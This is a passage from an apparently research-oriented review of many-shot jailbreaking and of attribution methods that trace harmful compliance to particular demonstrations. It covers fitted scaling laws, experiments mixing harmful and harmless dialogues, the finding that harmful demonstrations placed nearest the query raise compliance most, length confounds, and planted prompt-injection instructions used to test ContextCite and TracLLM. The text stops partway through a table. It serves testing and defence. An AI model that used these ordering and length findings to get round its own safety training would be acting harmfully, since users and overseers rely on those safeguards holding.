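Arora and colleagues also fitted the law to the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and compared it with the instruction-tuned version. Tuning had lowered the prior of the unsafe behaviours, but with enough demonstrations they became more likely than the alternatives in both versions. The researchers conclude that tuning changes only the prior, not the model's knowledge of each task. If so, a given demonstration should add the same amount to the log-odds in both versions, and an attribution method that measures influence in log-odds should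 give it the same score in both.

However, the fitted values for the base and tuned models differ in more than the prior. On the jailbreaking set, P₊ was 0.85 for the base model and 0.39 for the tuned one, while the efficiency coefficient rose from 0.015 to 0.035. On the personality questions, P₊ rose from 0.53–0.63 to 0.98–1, and the coefficient fell by more than half. Either tuning changed more than the prior, or the fitting procedure cannot separate the quantities reliably. Either way, a tester should not assume that the two versions will score the same.

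### Demonstrations of unequal strength

*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* uses a similar model with two modes, safe and harmful, but lets demonstrations differ. In its formula, the log-odds of the harmful mode are

L = L₀ + Σ aᵢ − Σ bⱼ − Σ gᵢₖ.

L₀ is the starting value, which safety training makes strongly negative. Each harmful demonstration i adds aᵢ, and each harmless demonstration j subtracts bⱼ. The last term subtracts gᵢₖ for every pair of harmful demonstrations that overlap in content, because the second of two similar examples provides little new evidence.

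This is much closer to what an attribution method needs, since it gives every demonstration a separate value that a tool could try to recover. The overlap term causes trouble in long prompts, however. If all harmful demonstrations have the same a and all pairs the same g, a demonstration added after k others contributes

a − k g,

which becomes negative once k exceeds a/g. With a = 0.2 and g = 0.002, every demonstration after the 101st would make the harmful reply less likely. Anil and colleagues saw no such reversal with 205 demonstrations. The term may be a reasonable approximation for short prompts, and the experiments that accompany the formula stop at 12 demonstrations.

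An exact version of the formula avoids this problem. It defines each demonstration's evidence as the log of its probability under the harmful mode divided by its probability under the safe mode, with both probabilities conditional on all the earlier demonstrations. Each value then already accounts for overlap, so overlap doesn't have to be subtracted separately. However, a demonstration's value now depends on its place in the order. If two demonstrations are near-duplicates, the first gets most of the credit. A tool that splits the credit equally would assign them different values but could still get the total right.

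Neither version has a term for how well a demonstration matches the target query. If each demonstration has a single fixed value, it is hard to explain why Anil and colleagues' discrimination demonstrations worked on discrimination queries but failed on deception queries.

### Shrinking steps or constant steps

The comparison below of the fitted power law and the Bayesian law follows from their formulas and is not a published result.

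Take the power law with K = 0, and a short reply that is already likely, so that its NLL is small. Its probability p is then close to 1, and 1 − p is approximately equal to the NLL. The log-odds are therefore about −log NLL, and substituting C n^(−α) gives

log-odds ≈ α ln n − ln C.

After n demonstrations, one more adds α ln((n + 1)/n), or about α/n, so the 100th demonstration adds about one-tenth as much as the 10th. Under the Bayesian law, the two add exactly the same amount.

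An invented example shows how far apart the two patterns are for a single demonstration, and how close for the curve as a whole. The power law here has C = 1 and α = 1, and the constant step makes the two curves agree at 10 and at 100 demonstrations:

| Demonstrations in place | Probability, power law | Next one adds | Probability, constant steps | Next one adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.100 | 90% | 0.026 |
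| 32 | 97% | 0.031 | 94% | 0.026 |
| 100 | 99% | 0.010 | 99% | 0.026 |

At 100 demonstrations, the next one has more than twice the effect under constant steps as under the other model. But between 10 and 100 demonstrations, the two models' probabilities differ by at most about three percentage points, far less than the error of any law on the jailbreaking set.

Both results hold only under certain conditions. For the power law, the approximation is good when the NLL is about 0.1 or less and poor when it is 2. The more general expression for the step is

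(α/n) × NLL/(1 − p).

When the NLL is large, the step is roughly α/n times the NLL, so on a long reply with an NLL of 400, one demonstration can add hundreds of times α/n. As n grows, the step shrinks faster than 1/n because the NLL is also falling, and a positive K makes it shrink faster still.

In the Bayesian law, the constant step applies to the log-odds of the complying task. The reply's log-odds follow them only while p is well above P₋ and well below P₊. This range is wide for the tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the personality questions, where P₊ is at least 0.98. On the jailbreaking set, P₊ caps the reply's probability at 0.39. Near that cap, another demonstration adds almost nothing to the reply's log-odds but still adds the same amount to the task's. A tool that scores the reply and a probe that tracks the task could then give different results, both correct.

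### Why a good fit leaves the question open

The personality questions should be the best place to tell the two patterns apart, because the replies are one word long and the laws fit the Llama models closely. However, the Bayesian law had a lower error than the power law on all three sets of questions for Llama 3.1 405B, but a higher error on all three for Llama 3.1 8B.

The bounded power law, which often fitted better than either, contains both patterns. Under the same conditions, its step is

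α/(n + n_c).

This is nearly constant when n is well below the bend at n_c, and close to α/n when n is well above it. Other patterns are possible. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), for instance, fits a model in which evidence grows less than proportionally with the number of demonstrations, so each demonstration adds less evidence than the one before.

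Averaging over queries makes the problem worse. In the Bayesian law with P₊ close to 1, the NLL for one query eventually falls exponentially, as B e^(−sn), where s is the constant step. On log-log axes this curve bends downwards, so the straight lines that Anil and colleagues found on the psychopathy questions look like evidence against constant steps. But each of their points is an average over many queries, and s may differ from one query to the next. If s follows a gamma distribution, a common bell-like or skewed shape for positive quantities, with shape α and rate n_c, the average NLL works out as exactly

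B (1 + n/n_c)^(−α).

This is the bounded power law with K = 0. Every query could therefore have constant steps while the average over queries followed a power law. In that case, a tool that found equal contributions from the tenth and the hundredth demonstration would be correct for every query, but a tester who relied on the average curve would judge it inaccurate.

The tester can avoid this by measuring each query separately, using short replies, and plotting the log-odds of the harmful reply at many shot counts. Constant steps give a straight line against n, and steps of α/n give a straight line against ln n. Whatever the plot's shape, the steps measured for that query are a safer standard for judging the tool than either formula.

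## Which demonstrations matter in mixed prompts

The curves and formulas so far mostly describe prompts in which every demonstration is harmful. Such prompts cannot show whether the model responds to the harmful requests or only to an assistant that always complies. The Bayesian model does not settle this either, because it does not specify whether an assistant's help with a harmless request counts as evidence that it will comply with a harmful one. Dai and Patel separated the two explanations by mixing harmful and harmless dialogues in controlled numbers. A tester can use their results to check a tracing tool's output for groups of demonstrations and for positions in the prompt, but not for single dialogues.

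### How the mixed prompts work

The assistant does what the user asks in both the harmful and the harmless dialogues, and only the request differs. Dai and Patel tested four open models: Llama-3.1-8B from Meta, OLMo-3.1-32B from the Allen Institute for AI, Gemma-4-31B from Google and GPT-OSS-20B from OpenAI. Each prompt presented up to 128 dialogues as earlier turns of the conversation and ended with one of 1,404 harmful target queries from three public benchmarks. They ran each query with two random draws of dialogues, giving 2,808 answers per condition. In the main experiments, the harmless dialogues came first and the harmful ones last, next to the target query.

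The classifier WildGuard judged whether each answer was a refusal, reading only the target query and the answer. This was a sensible precaution, because a tester who gave it the whole many-shot prompt could mistake a classifier error for a failure of the model being tested. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 safety classifiers on harmful passages surrounded by harmless text. WildGuard recognised 86 per cent of the harmful cases in texts of about 250 words but almost none in texts of 32,000 words, partly because it often stopped answering in the required format.

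If b is the number of harmless dialogues and h the number of harmful ones, the three hypotheses are:

- Total count: the harmful-response rate depends only on b + h.
- Harmful count: it depends only on h.
- Joint count: it depends on b and h separately, and harmless dialogues may raise or lower it.

The total-count hypothesis predicts that swapping harmless dialogues for harmful ones doesn't change the compliance rate. Dai and Patel compared prompts that were 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent harmful, at six totals from 4 to 128 dialogues. For Llama, OLMo and Gemma, the rate generally rose with the harmful share, and statistical tests rejected the hypothesis at every total. GPT-OSS-20B rarely complied with any mixture, and its rate differed little between them.

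Harmful and harmless dialogues could also differ in length or subject. Dai and Patel cut every dialogue off at 2,000 characters, which limits the difference in length but doesn't remove it. They therefore repeated the comparison with two other sets of harmless dialogues. One set used harmless requests on sensitive-sounding subjects. For the other, a language model rewrote each harmful request as a harmless one with a similar sentence structure, so that a request for instructions to build a bomb became one for instructions to build a PC. A shorter cut-off brought these dialogues closer in length to the harmful ones. The trends were the same with both sets. For the three susceptible models, the harmfulness of the demonstrated request therefore matters, and a tool that gives both kinds of dialogue the same score is wrong.

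### What harmless dialogues add or take away

To decide between the other two hypotheses, Dai and Patel held h at 8, 16 or 32 and varied b. They then fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds of a harmful reply:

log-odds = β₀ + β₁ log(h + 1) + β₂ log(b + 1)

β₂ is zero if only harmful dialogues have an effect, negative if harmless dialogues make the model safer, and positive if they make it less safe. The last column below, calculated from the fitted coefficients, shows how adding 32 harmless dialogues changes the odds of a harmful reply.

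| Model | Harmful-response rate with no demonstrations | β₂ | Odds after 32 harmless dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.8% | −0.178 | × 0.54 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 22.4% | −0.201 | × 0.50 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 15.7% | −0.012 | × 0.96 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.3% | +0.032 | × 1.12 |

For Llama and Gemma, 32 harmless dialogues roughly halve the odds, which would lower a rate of 50 per cent to about a third. OLMo's coefficient doesn't differ detectably from zero. Its p-value of 0.11 implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of about −0.026 to 0.003, so any protective effect is at most about a seventh of Llama's. GPT-OSS-20B's coefficient is significant at the usual threshold, but it would raise a rate of 10 per cent only to about 11 per cent.

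Given these coefficients, the scores of the harmless dialogues should sum, in log-odds, to a clearly negative number for Llama and Gemma and to about zero for OLMo. A tool whose scores cannot be negative can't reproduce the result for Llama and Gemma. The regression is less helpful for checking the scores of individual dialogues. Its use of log(b + 1) assumes that each further harmless dialogue has a smaller effect than the one before, as in the power law, and the fit doesn't test that assumption. Dai and Patel also report β₂ but not β₁, so the effect of harmless dialogues can't be compared with that of harmful ones.

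Influence scores can sum to a negative total even when a prompt contains many harmful demonstrations. With 16 harmful and 48 harmless dialogues in random order, Llama answered 15.8 per cent of the target queries, less than half its rate with no demonstrations. The harmful dialogues may still have raised the rate above what it would have been with the harmless ones alone. If so, a correct tool would give the harmful dialogues a positive total and the harmless ones a larger negative total.

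A further complication is that Llama answers a third of the queries without any demonstrations. A tester should drop those queries, or at least measure how Llama responds to each query without demonstrations.

Harmless dialogues protect Llama and Gemma, but the reason is less certain. Dai and Patel suggest that ordinary helpful exchanges reinforce the model's role as a helpful and harmless assistant. But adding dialogues also makes the prompt longer, and the added text may draw attention away from the harmful demonstrations. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) tested how well small models retrieved a fact from a long prompt. Neutral filler did almost no harm in most of the models, but statements in the same format as the fact reduced accuracy sharply, mainly when they gave the same item a different value. Harmless dialogues have the same format as harmful ones and might compete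 with them in a similar way. Replacing the harmless dialogues with neutral text of equal length would help distinguish between these explanations. If the protection remained, the model's role as a helpful assistant could not be the explanation.

### Why the end of the prompt matters most

Dai and Patel next kept 32 harmful and 32 harmless dialogues in the prompt and changed only their order. The three susceptible models complied most when the harmful dialogues came last, less when the two kinds alternated or were in random order, and least when the harmful dialogues came first or in the middle, between two blocks of 16 harmless ones. Moving the harmful dialogues from first to last raised compliance by 35 percentage points for Gemma, about 19 for Llama and 13 for OLMo. Order made almost no difference for GPT-OSS-20B.

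The first and middle positions gave nearly identical rates, although the middle block is 16 dialogues closer to the query, so the influence of the harmful dialogues doesn't fade evenly with distance. In these prompts, it seems to depend on whether any of them are among the last 16.

The order of the dialogues made a larger difference when only 16 of the 64 were harmful. Gemma complied with 51.1 per cent of queries when the harmful dialogues came last, and with 22 to 32 per cent in the other orders. Its rate with no demonstrations was 22.4 per cent, so the 64 dialogues together added about 1.3 to the log-odds of compliance when the harmful ones came last and about zero in the least effective order. A tool that scores each dialogue by its content alone would give both orders the same total, so it would be wrong about at least one.

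Single demonstrations show a similar pattern. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* tested one safety demonstration at different positions in prompts with 32 harmful ones. On HarmBench queries, the harmful-response rate for Llama-3.1-8B was 63.5 per cent without the safety demonstration, 58.0 with it at the start and 42.5 with it in the middle. Placing it at the end reduced the rate to 4.2 per cent, but there it came after the target query, immediately before the reply, and may have worked for reasons other than recency. The difference between the start and the middle is therefore better evidence that recency matters.

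Models can also favour recent examples on harmless tasks. In *SMMILE* (2025), a set of medical questions with images, accuracy rose by up to 71 points when the last example had the same answer as the question, compared with prompts where such examples came earlier. But *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (2025) cites work in which ChatGPT mostly favoured the labels listed first, so testers should measure the effect of position in the model they are studying.

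*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traced how three small base models label sentences from up to twelve examples. About ninety attention heads copied labels from examples that matched the new sentence, while about two dozen others suppressed whichever label had appeared last. Disabling the second group biased the models towards the most recent label. If jailbreak prompts engage similar components, the recency effect that a tester measures is what remains after some of them have suppressed it, and a tool that looks inside the model but detects only the copying heads would overstate the influence of the last dialogues.

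The order experiment has its own confound, because moving the harmful dialogues away from the query also moves harmless ones next to it. In Llama and Gemma, harmless dialogues have the opposite effect, so part of the difference may come from harmless dialogues being more effective near the query. The smaller difference in OLMo, where harmless dialogues have no detectable effect overall, fits this explanation but doesn't establish it. Replacing the harmless dialogues with neutral text would separate the two effects.

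These results don't rule out an effect from distant demonstrations. When Anil and colleagues lengthened their prompts, they added demonstrations only at the end farthest from the query, and the harmful-response rate kept rising up to 205 demonstrations. Distant demonstrations may have little effect when harmless dialogues separate them from the query, but still raise the rate when all the nearer demonstrations are harmful too.

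### One model at three stages of training

Dai and Patel ran the same experiment on published versions of OLMo from three stages of training. The first had been through supervised fine-tuning. The second had also been through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to prefer the better one. The third, the final model, had also been through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

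After supervised fine-tuning, β₂ was +0.092, so harmless dialogues made the model more likely to answer harmful queries. Adding 32 of them would multiply the odds of an answer by about 1.4. After DPO, the coefficient was −0.011, not detectably different from zero. It barely changed in the final model, although the overall harmful-response rate fell further.

Dai and Patel conclude that preference training is the stage that stops general helpfulness from leading to harmful compliance. The comparison supports this for one model family, but it cannot separate the effect of the training method from that of the data, because both changed together. According to the developers' technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), the preference data for the reasoning models includes safety prompts. Similar data might have had a similar effect under another method.

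For a tester, the fact that the change happened matters more than the reason for it. The two versions can serve as the pair of models in a known-cause test, like the one built on Ackerman and Panickssery's trained and untuned Llama. Given the same mixed prompts, a correct tool should assign the harmless dialogues a positive total in the first version and a total near zero in the second.

### Copying a format without complying

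A model can pick up several things from the same demonstrations. To measure two of them separately, Dai and Patel began every demonstrated reply with a fixed phrase ("Answer:" in one version) and checked whether the model's reply began with it too. The prompts again contained 32 harmful and 32 harmless dialogues.

Llama copied the neutral phrase in 86.9 per cent of its refusals, so it had learned the format without learning to comply. Gemma almost never copied the phrase when it refused. OLMo copied the format in some refusals, but less often than Llama. GPT-OSS-20B usually gave a standard refusal without the format.

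Llama's copying of format also stayed separate from its compliance with harmful requests as the mixture changed. As the share of harmful demonstrations rose from 25 to 75 per cent, Llama's harmful-response rate went from 10.5 points below its starting level to 17 points above it, while it copied the neutral phrase in 86 to 92 per cent of replies throughout. A probe that detected only whether Llama was imitating its examples would read high in every case and miss the change in compliance. In Gemma, format and compliance go together, so the same probe might appear to work.

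If all demonstrated replies begin with the same phrase, and so does the fixed harmful reply, Llama will give those first tokens a high probability even when it is about to refuse. Part of the fall in NLL then comes from the shared format. A tester can exclude the shared opening from the score, or compute its NLL separately and check whether the tool's explanations differ between the opening and the rest of the reply.

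### Whether length is the real cause

Kim and colleagues challenge the assumption behind all of this, that the harmful demonstrations are what weakens refusal. They tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. The length of the prompt made much more difference than the number of dialogues, which they varied by filling prompts of the same length with fewer long dialogues or more short ones. Harmless or meaningless filler sometimes weakened refusal as much as harmful demonstrations did, and in Llama models sometimes more. If this held generally, a tool that traced the failure to particular harmful dialogues would give a plausible but wrong answer.

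However, the main experiments also included an instruction that pushed the model towards answering. In preliminary runs with a harmless instruction, the models mostly refused even after harmful demonstrations, though they answered somewhat more often near their maximum prompt length. The filler results could therefore be due to length, the instruction, or both. Length may weaken refusal only when something else in the prompt already works against refusal.

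Kim and colleagues kept 50 queries that their models refused with no demonstrations, but they ran that check under the harmless instruction, so some of the answers in the main experiments could be due to the adverse instruction alone. The sample is also small. With 50 queries, a measured rate of 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, compared with under 3 points for 1,404 queries. Comparisons on the same queries are more precise.

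The finding that length matters more than the number of demonstrations is weaker evidence than it looks for another reason. At a fixed prompt length, fewer demonstrations means longer ones, and a long demonstration may teach the model more than a short one. Arora and colleagues found this tendency in their small artificial models. If a demonstration's influence grew in proportion to its length, 128 long dialogues would have the same total effect as 512 short ones filling the same prompt length. The number of demonstrations would then seem unimportant, and length would appear to be the cause, even if only harmful content mattered. This cannot explain the results with filler.

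A better way to separate the two is to lengthen each item without adding anything relevant. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) did this for ordinary tasks in which a model processes many items in one prompt. With the number of items fixed, padding them from about 136 tokens to 326 had little effect on the success rate. These tasks are quite different from many-shot jailbreaking, but the same design would work for demonstrations.

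The two teams' results conflict most directly on Llama-3.1-8B, which both tested. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, harmless dialogues weakened the model's refusals more than harmful ones did. In Dai and Patel's experiments, harmless dialogues strengthened its refusals and harmful ones weakened them. That difference remained when the two kinds of dialogue had similar lengths, so length alone cannot explain it.

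The adverse instruction, the range of prompt lengths, or both may explain the conflict. At 2,000 characters each, 128 dialogues come to at most 256,000 characters, or very roughly 64,000 tokens. That is half the length of the longest prompt Kim and colleagues used, and some of their sharpest increases came near that maximum. Dai and Patel's results are therefore the better guide for prompts of moderate length with no extra instruction, but they don't show what happens close to the limit of the context window.

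Safety training may also have contributed. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes fine-tuning on examples of the model behaving safely after unsafe demonstrations, and reports that this largely neutralised attacks with up to 256 demonstrations. Such training targets harmful demonstrations and might do less against other long text. Consistent with this, Kim and colleagues found that the base version of Llama-3.1-8B was more vulnerable to harmful dialogues than to harmless ones, whereas the tuned version resisted harmful dialogues better and harmless ones less well.

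### What length does without demonstrations

In *LongSafety*, Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) measured how long prompts without demonstrations affect safety by giving models unsafe instructions together with long documents. In one experiment, they compared random words, documents on other subjects and documents related to the instruction, all of the same length. Related documents produced the lowest safety rates in all four models, but the kind of text mattered much less for Llama 3.1 than for GPT-4o and its smaller version. As the text grew longer, safety fell steadily in the Llama models, while in the GPT-4o models it dropped sharply with the first 500 words of related text and then hardly changed.

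These results give the length hypothesis some support for Llama 3.1, this time without many-shot demonstrations. They don't fully isolate length, because the longer documents also contained more text about the unsafe subject. They also suggest that the same control could matter a great deal in one model and very little in another.

Refusal rates can even move in opposite directions for different models. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) added up to 200,000 tokens of padding to harmful tasks given to agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. With random tokens after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5 per cent to about 40. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80 per cent to about 10 according to the abstract, or by half according to the results section. GPT-5 refused most tasks at every length tested.

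The padding also made the agents worse at harmless tasks. Grok 4 Fast's score on these fell to zero at 200,000 tokens, and GPT-4.1-nano's fell from 80 per cent to 40. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the extra refusals. A change in refusal rate may therefore reflect a general loss of ability rather than a change in how the model treats harmful requests. A tester can check for this by ending the same long prompts with harmless target queries and measuring whether the model still answers them properly.

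### The controls a tester needs

To establish that harmful demonstrations are the cause, a tester should run the same target queries after several kinds of prompt, with no added instruction in any of them:

| Text before the target query | Compare with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | The model's own starting rate |
| Neutral text | Nothing | Prompt length |
| Harmless dialogues of the same total length | Neutral text | An assistant that complies with harmless requests |
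| Harmful dialogues of the same number and length | Harmless dialogues | Harmful content |

The differences are easiest to interpret in log-odds. Some could well be negative, such as the difference between harmless dialogues and neutral text in Llama and Gemma. Each model needs its own measurements, since even the starting rates of the four models that Dai and Patel tested range from 10.3 to 33.8 per cent.

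The neutral text should be ordinary text that the model can read. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tried to isolate length by hiding the filler from the model's attention while keeping the gap it left, and performance still fell by at least 7.9 per cent at 30,000 hidden tokens. Liu argues that such a gap is unlike anything in training. In one small model, hiding 32,000 tokens of filler lowered accuracy on a retrieval task by 46 points, while the same filler had no effect when it was visible. On a test of general knowledge, 4,096 tokens of blank space lowered that model's score from 59.1 to 36.0 per cent, while neutral text lowered it only to 57.5. These tests used small models and harmless tasks, but a tester can avoid the problem simply by using readable text.

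A tester can also vary length while keeping the share of harmful text constant, and compare the result with prompts where that share shrinks. Chen and colleagues did this in their study of safety classifiers. They surrounded a harmful passage with harmless text in one set of prompts, and repeated the passage until it filled the prompt in another. From the shortest prompts to the longest, detection fell by 51 points in the first set and by 18 in the second. Most of the loss in the first set therefore came from the shrinking share of harmful text. The 18-point drop in the second set is a reason to measure the effect of length instead of assuming it is zero.

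Testers should randomise the order of the dialogues, because a fixed order mixes the effect of a dialogue's content with the effect of its position. Kim and colleagues shuffled their examples five times for each experiment. Dai and Patel's main experiments always put the harmful dialogues last, so their estimates for harmless dialogues apply to dialogues far from the query. Testers should record each random order as well as averaging over them, since the average hides the effect of position, which a good tool ought to find.

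If the experiment requires an extra instruction, the tester should put it in every condition, including the one with no other text, and repeat all the conditions without it. Suppose that the instruction alone raises the harmful-response rate from 2 to 10 per cent, filler alone raises it to 4, and both together raise it to 40. Neither is the sole cause, so it would be equally wrong for a tool to attribute all of the increase to the filler or none of it.

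Dai and Patel used the harmless rewrites only as a group, but with these controls in place, the rewrites could also be used to study single dialogues. Because each rewrite keeps roughly the sentence structure of a harmful request, a tester could swap one harmful dialogue for its rewrite and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged. The change in the model's reply would then measure the effect of that dialogue's harmful content in that position.

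## Attribution by removing demonstrations

Many attribution methods delete part of the prompt, rather than rewriting a demonstration, and recompute the probability of the model's original reply. Each recomputation is one model run. The methods differ in which parts they delete together and how they turn the results into scores. For a prompt with hundreds of similar demonstrations, these choices can change a score thirtyfold.

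### Leave-one-out and AttriBoT

Leave-one-out scores each demonstration by how much the reply's NLL rises when the tester deletes only that demonstration. A prompt with n demonstrations takes n + 1 runs, one on the full prompt and the rest on prompts just one demonstration shorter.

*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) combined several ways to reduce the computation that leave-one-out needs. The text before a deleted part stays the same, so a program can store the model's computations for that text and reuse them. In theory this halves the computation, and in practice it made the method 1.6 times as fast. A second method scores whole groups, such as paragraphs, by deleting each in turn, then runs leave-one-out on a prompt containing only the groups with the highest scores. A third computes the scores on a smaller model of the same family. Scores from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters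 had a correlation of 0.94 with those from the 70-billion version, and scores from a 1-billion model had a correlation of 0.88. Together, these shortcuts could make leave-one-out more than 300 times faster.

The experiments used three question-answering datasets with no planted malicious text. They measured accuracy against the large model's own leave-one-out scores, so the results show how well AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out, not whether leave-one-out finds the cause. The small-model shortcut also looks risky for jailbreaks, because models of different sizes may have had different safety training and may respond to added demonstrations at different rates.

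### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's earnings among its members. To apply it here, imagine starting with no demonstrations and adding them one at a time in a random order. Each one lowers the NLL by some amount when it arrives, and its Shapley value is the average of that amount over all possible orders:

φ_i = average over orders of [NLL(S) − NLL(S with i added)],

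where S is the set of demonstrations that came before i. The order determines which demonstrations are present at each step and need not change where they stand in the prompt.

*Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) explains that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four conditions. Two of these are that the scores add up to the total effect and that parts that contribute equally to every combination get equal scores. *DemoShapley* (2024) applies the rule to in-context demonstrations.

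Testers sample a few orders of the 255 demonstrations because there are too many to try them all. Each order takes one run per demonstration, so 20 orders would take 5,100 runs.

### ContextCite

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, found a way to use fewer runs than there are parts to score. The method has four steps:

1. Make shortened prompts by keeping or dropping each part at random, with equal probability.
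2. Compute the probability p of the original reply after each shortened prompt.
3. Convert p to log-odds, because probabilities stop at 0 and 1 and so suit a linear model badly.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which parts are present. The weight of each part is its score.

The output is the log-odds of the whole reply, or of one chosen statement in it, whereas AttriBoT uses the log-probability. The fit uses the LASSO, a regression that penalises large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. This suits texts in which a statement depends on only a few sentences. The number of runs needed then grows in proportion to the number of parts that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of parts.

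Cohen-Wang and colleagues judged the scores by two measures that later work also uses. The top-k drop is the fall in the reply's log-probability when the k highest-scoring parts are removed. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) measures how well the scores predict the effect of removing random sets of parts. For each removal, the tester adds up the scores of the remaining parts to get a prediction, then computes the reply's actual probability. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predictions and the actual probabilities, so an LDS of 1 means the scores rank all the shortened prompts correctly.

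With only 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out and methods based on attention, gradients and text similarity. The tests covered news summaries and two question-answering datasets, one of which used Wikipedia articles averaging 166 sentences. Using up to 256 runs could improve the scores.

The researchers also planted malicious instructions in documents and checked whether ContextCite gave them the highest score. On Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, it did so for 90 per cent of 20 handwritten instructions and 85 per cent of 22 computer-optimised strings. A different optimised attack succeeded on Llama-3-8B in 91 of 100 documents, and ContextCite ranked the planted text first in 90 of those 91. The headline figure of more than 95 per cent mostly reflects this last set, which was the largest.

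One of ContextCite's failures was probably due to an error in the test. An optimised string was planted to make Phi-3-mini refuse to summarise an article about a town in New York, but ContextCite gave the highest score to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire. Phi-3-mini also refused without the planted string, so ContextCite may well have been right even though the test counted its answer as wrong.

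### TracLLM

*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) searches for the few texts in a prompt most responsible for a reply. It divides the prompt into groups, scores each group, keeps the K best and splits each of those in half, repeating until K single texts remain. The scores come from three methods: Shapley values, leave-one-out, and the probability of the reply when a group is the only context. Each text gets the highest of its three scores. Shapley values normally average a group's contributions over different orders of adding groups, but *TracLLM* averages only the largest 20 per cent, because a text may matter only when a related text is already present.

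In their main experiment, they inserted the same malicious instruction at five random places in a long document, split the document into passages of 100 words and asked each method for five passages. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts:

| Method | Precision | Recall | Seconds per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 0.13 | 192 |
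| Shapley, 5 orders | 0.68 | 0.55 | 456 |
| Shapley, 20 orders | 0.95 | 0.78 | 1,876 |
| ContextCite, 500 runs | 0.72 | 0.60 | 411 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 404 |
| Each passage alone | 0.94 | 0.77 | 4 |

Precision is the share of returned passages that contained planted text, and recall is the share of planted passages that the method returned. Recall stays below precision partly because an instruction can run across two passages, so there can be more than five planted passages to find.

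Scoring each passage alone, the method that needs the least computation, did as well as TracLLM here because each copy of the instruction was enough to mislead the model by itself. When Wang and colleagues planted two texts that worked only together, this method found 14 per cent of the planted texts on GPT-4o-mini, while TracLLM found 95 per cent.

Removing the passages that TracLLM identified also stopped the attack. With three planted instructions, the attack succeeded on 77 per cent of the MuSiQue questions before removal and 3 per cent after. When the researchers planted ten instructions, they repeated the search until the answer changed, which took 2.11 searches on average.

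Applied to 255 demonstrations, the methods would need roughly these numbers of runs:

| Method | Runs | What one score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 256 | Effect of removal from the full prompt |
| AttriBoT, 17 groups, best 3 kept | 64 | Effect of removal from a shortened prompt |
| Shapley, 20 orders | 5,100 | Average effect in prompts of every size |
| ContextCite | 32–256 | Average effect in prompts about half full |
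| TracLLM, K = 5 | 1,200 for its Shapley scores | Effect among a shrinking set of candidates |

### How copies hide one another

Leave-one-out did badly on the repeated instructions because removing any one copy left four others that still misled the model. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same failure in teams of AI agents where every agent has an identical clone.

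ContextCite is less vulnerable only when there are few copies. Suppose any one of m copies is enough to produce the reply. A copy then makes a difference only in the shortened prompts that omit all the others, which are 1/2^(m−1) of the total. With two copies, each gets half of the effect, so their scores add up to the full effect. With five, each gets a sixteenth, and the total is less than a third. With ten, the total is 2 per cent. The LASSO reduces these scores further.

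Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured this on long documents that state the same fact in more than one place, such as a chart and the text describing it. They covered the occurrence marked in the benchmark's answer key and asked the question again, then repeated this with every known occurrence covered. In 41 to 56 per cent of the cases that the models had first answered correctly, they were still correct with the marked occurrence covered but wrong with all of them covered. Each of the four models had only 25 to 32 initially correct cases, but even the lowest confidence bound was above 22 per cent. They also ran ContextCite on one of the models. When a copy was present, the marked passage got about a third of its usual score, and all the occurrences together got about as much as a single one normally would. This fits the calculation for small numbers of copies.

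Researchers disagree about what the right scores would be. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) points out that two identical contributors each get half of the Shapley credit, although either could be removed without loss, and treats this as a failure to detect redundancy. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) proposes a method that credits a part only with what the rest of the prompt cannot supply. If a prompt were full of interchangeable demonstrations, this method would give each of them a score near zero. Those scores would correctly show that no single demonstration is indispensable, but they would not explain why the model complied.

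### One prompt, three correct scores

The demonstrations in a many-shot jailbreak are not exact copies, and one alone usually isn't enough. Each adds a little to the effect of the others. To see what the methods return in this case, suppose that 255 demonstrations are interchangeable and that the harmful reply follows a simple case of the bounded power law:

NLL = 4(1 + n)^(−0.5)

The NLL is 4 with no demonstrations and 4/16 = 0.25 with 255, so the probability of the harmful reply rises from 2 to 78 per cent. The total effect to explain is the 3.75 drop in NLL.

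Leave-one-out compares the NLL with 254 demonstrations, 0.25049, to the NLL with all 255, 0.25, so each demonstration scores 0.00049. Shapley values must be equal and add up to the total drop in NLL, 3.75, so each is 3.75/255 = 0.0147. A linear model fitted to prompts containing about half of the demonstrations, chosen at random, measures the slope of the NLL curve at around 127 demonstrations, which is about 0.0014 per demonstration.

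| Method | Score of each demonstration | Sum of all 255 | Share of total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.00049 | 0.12 | 3% |
| Linear fit, half-full prompts | 0.0014 | 0.35 | 9% |
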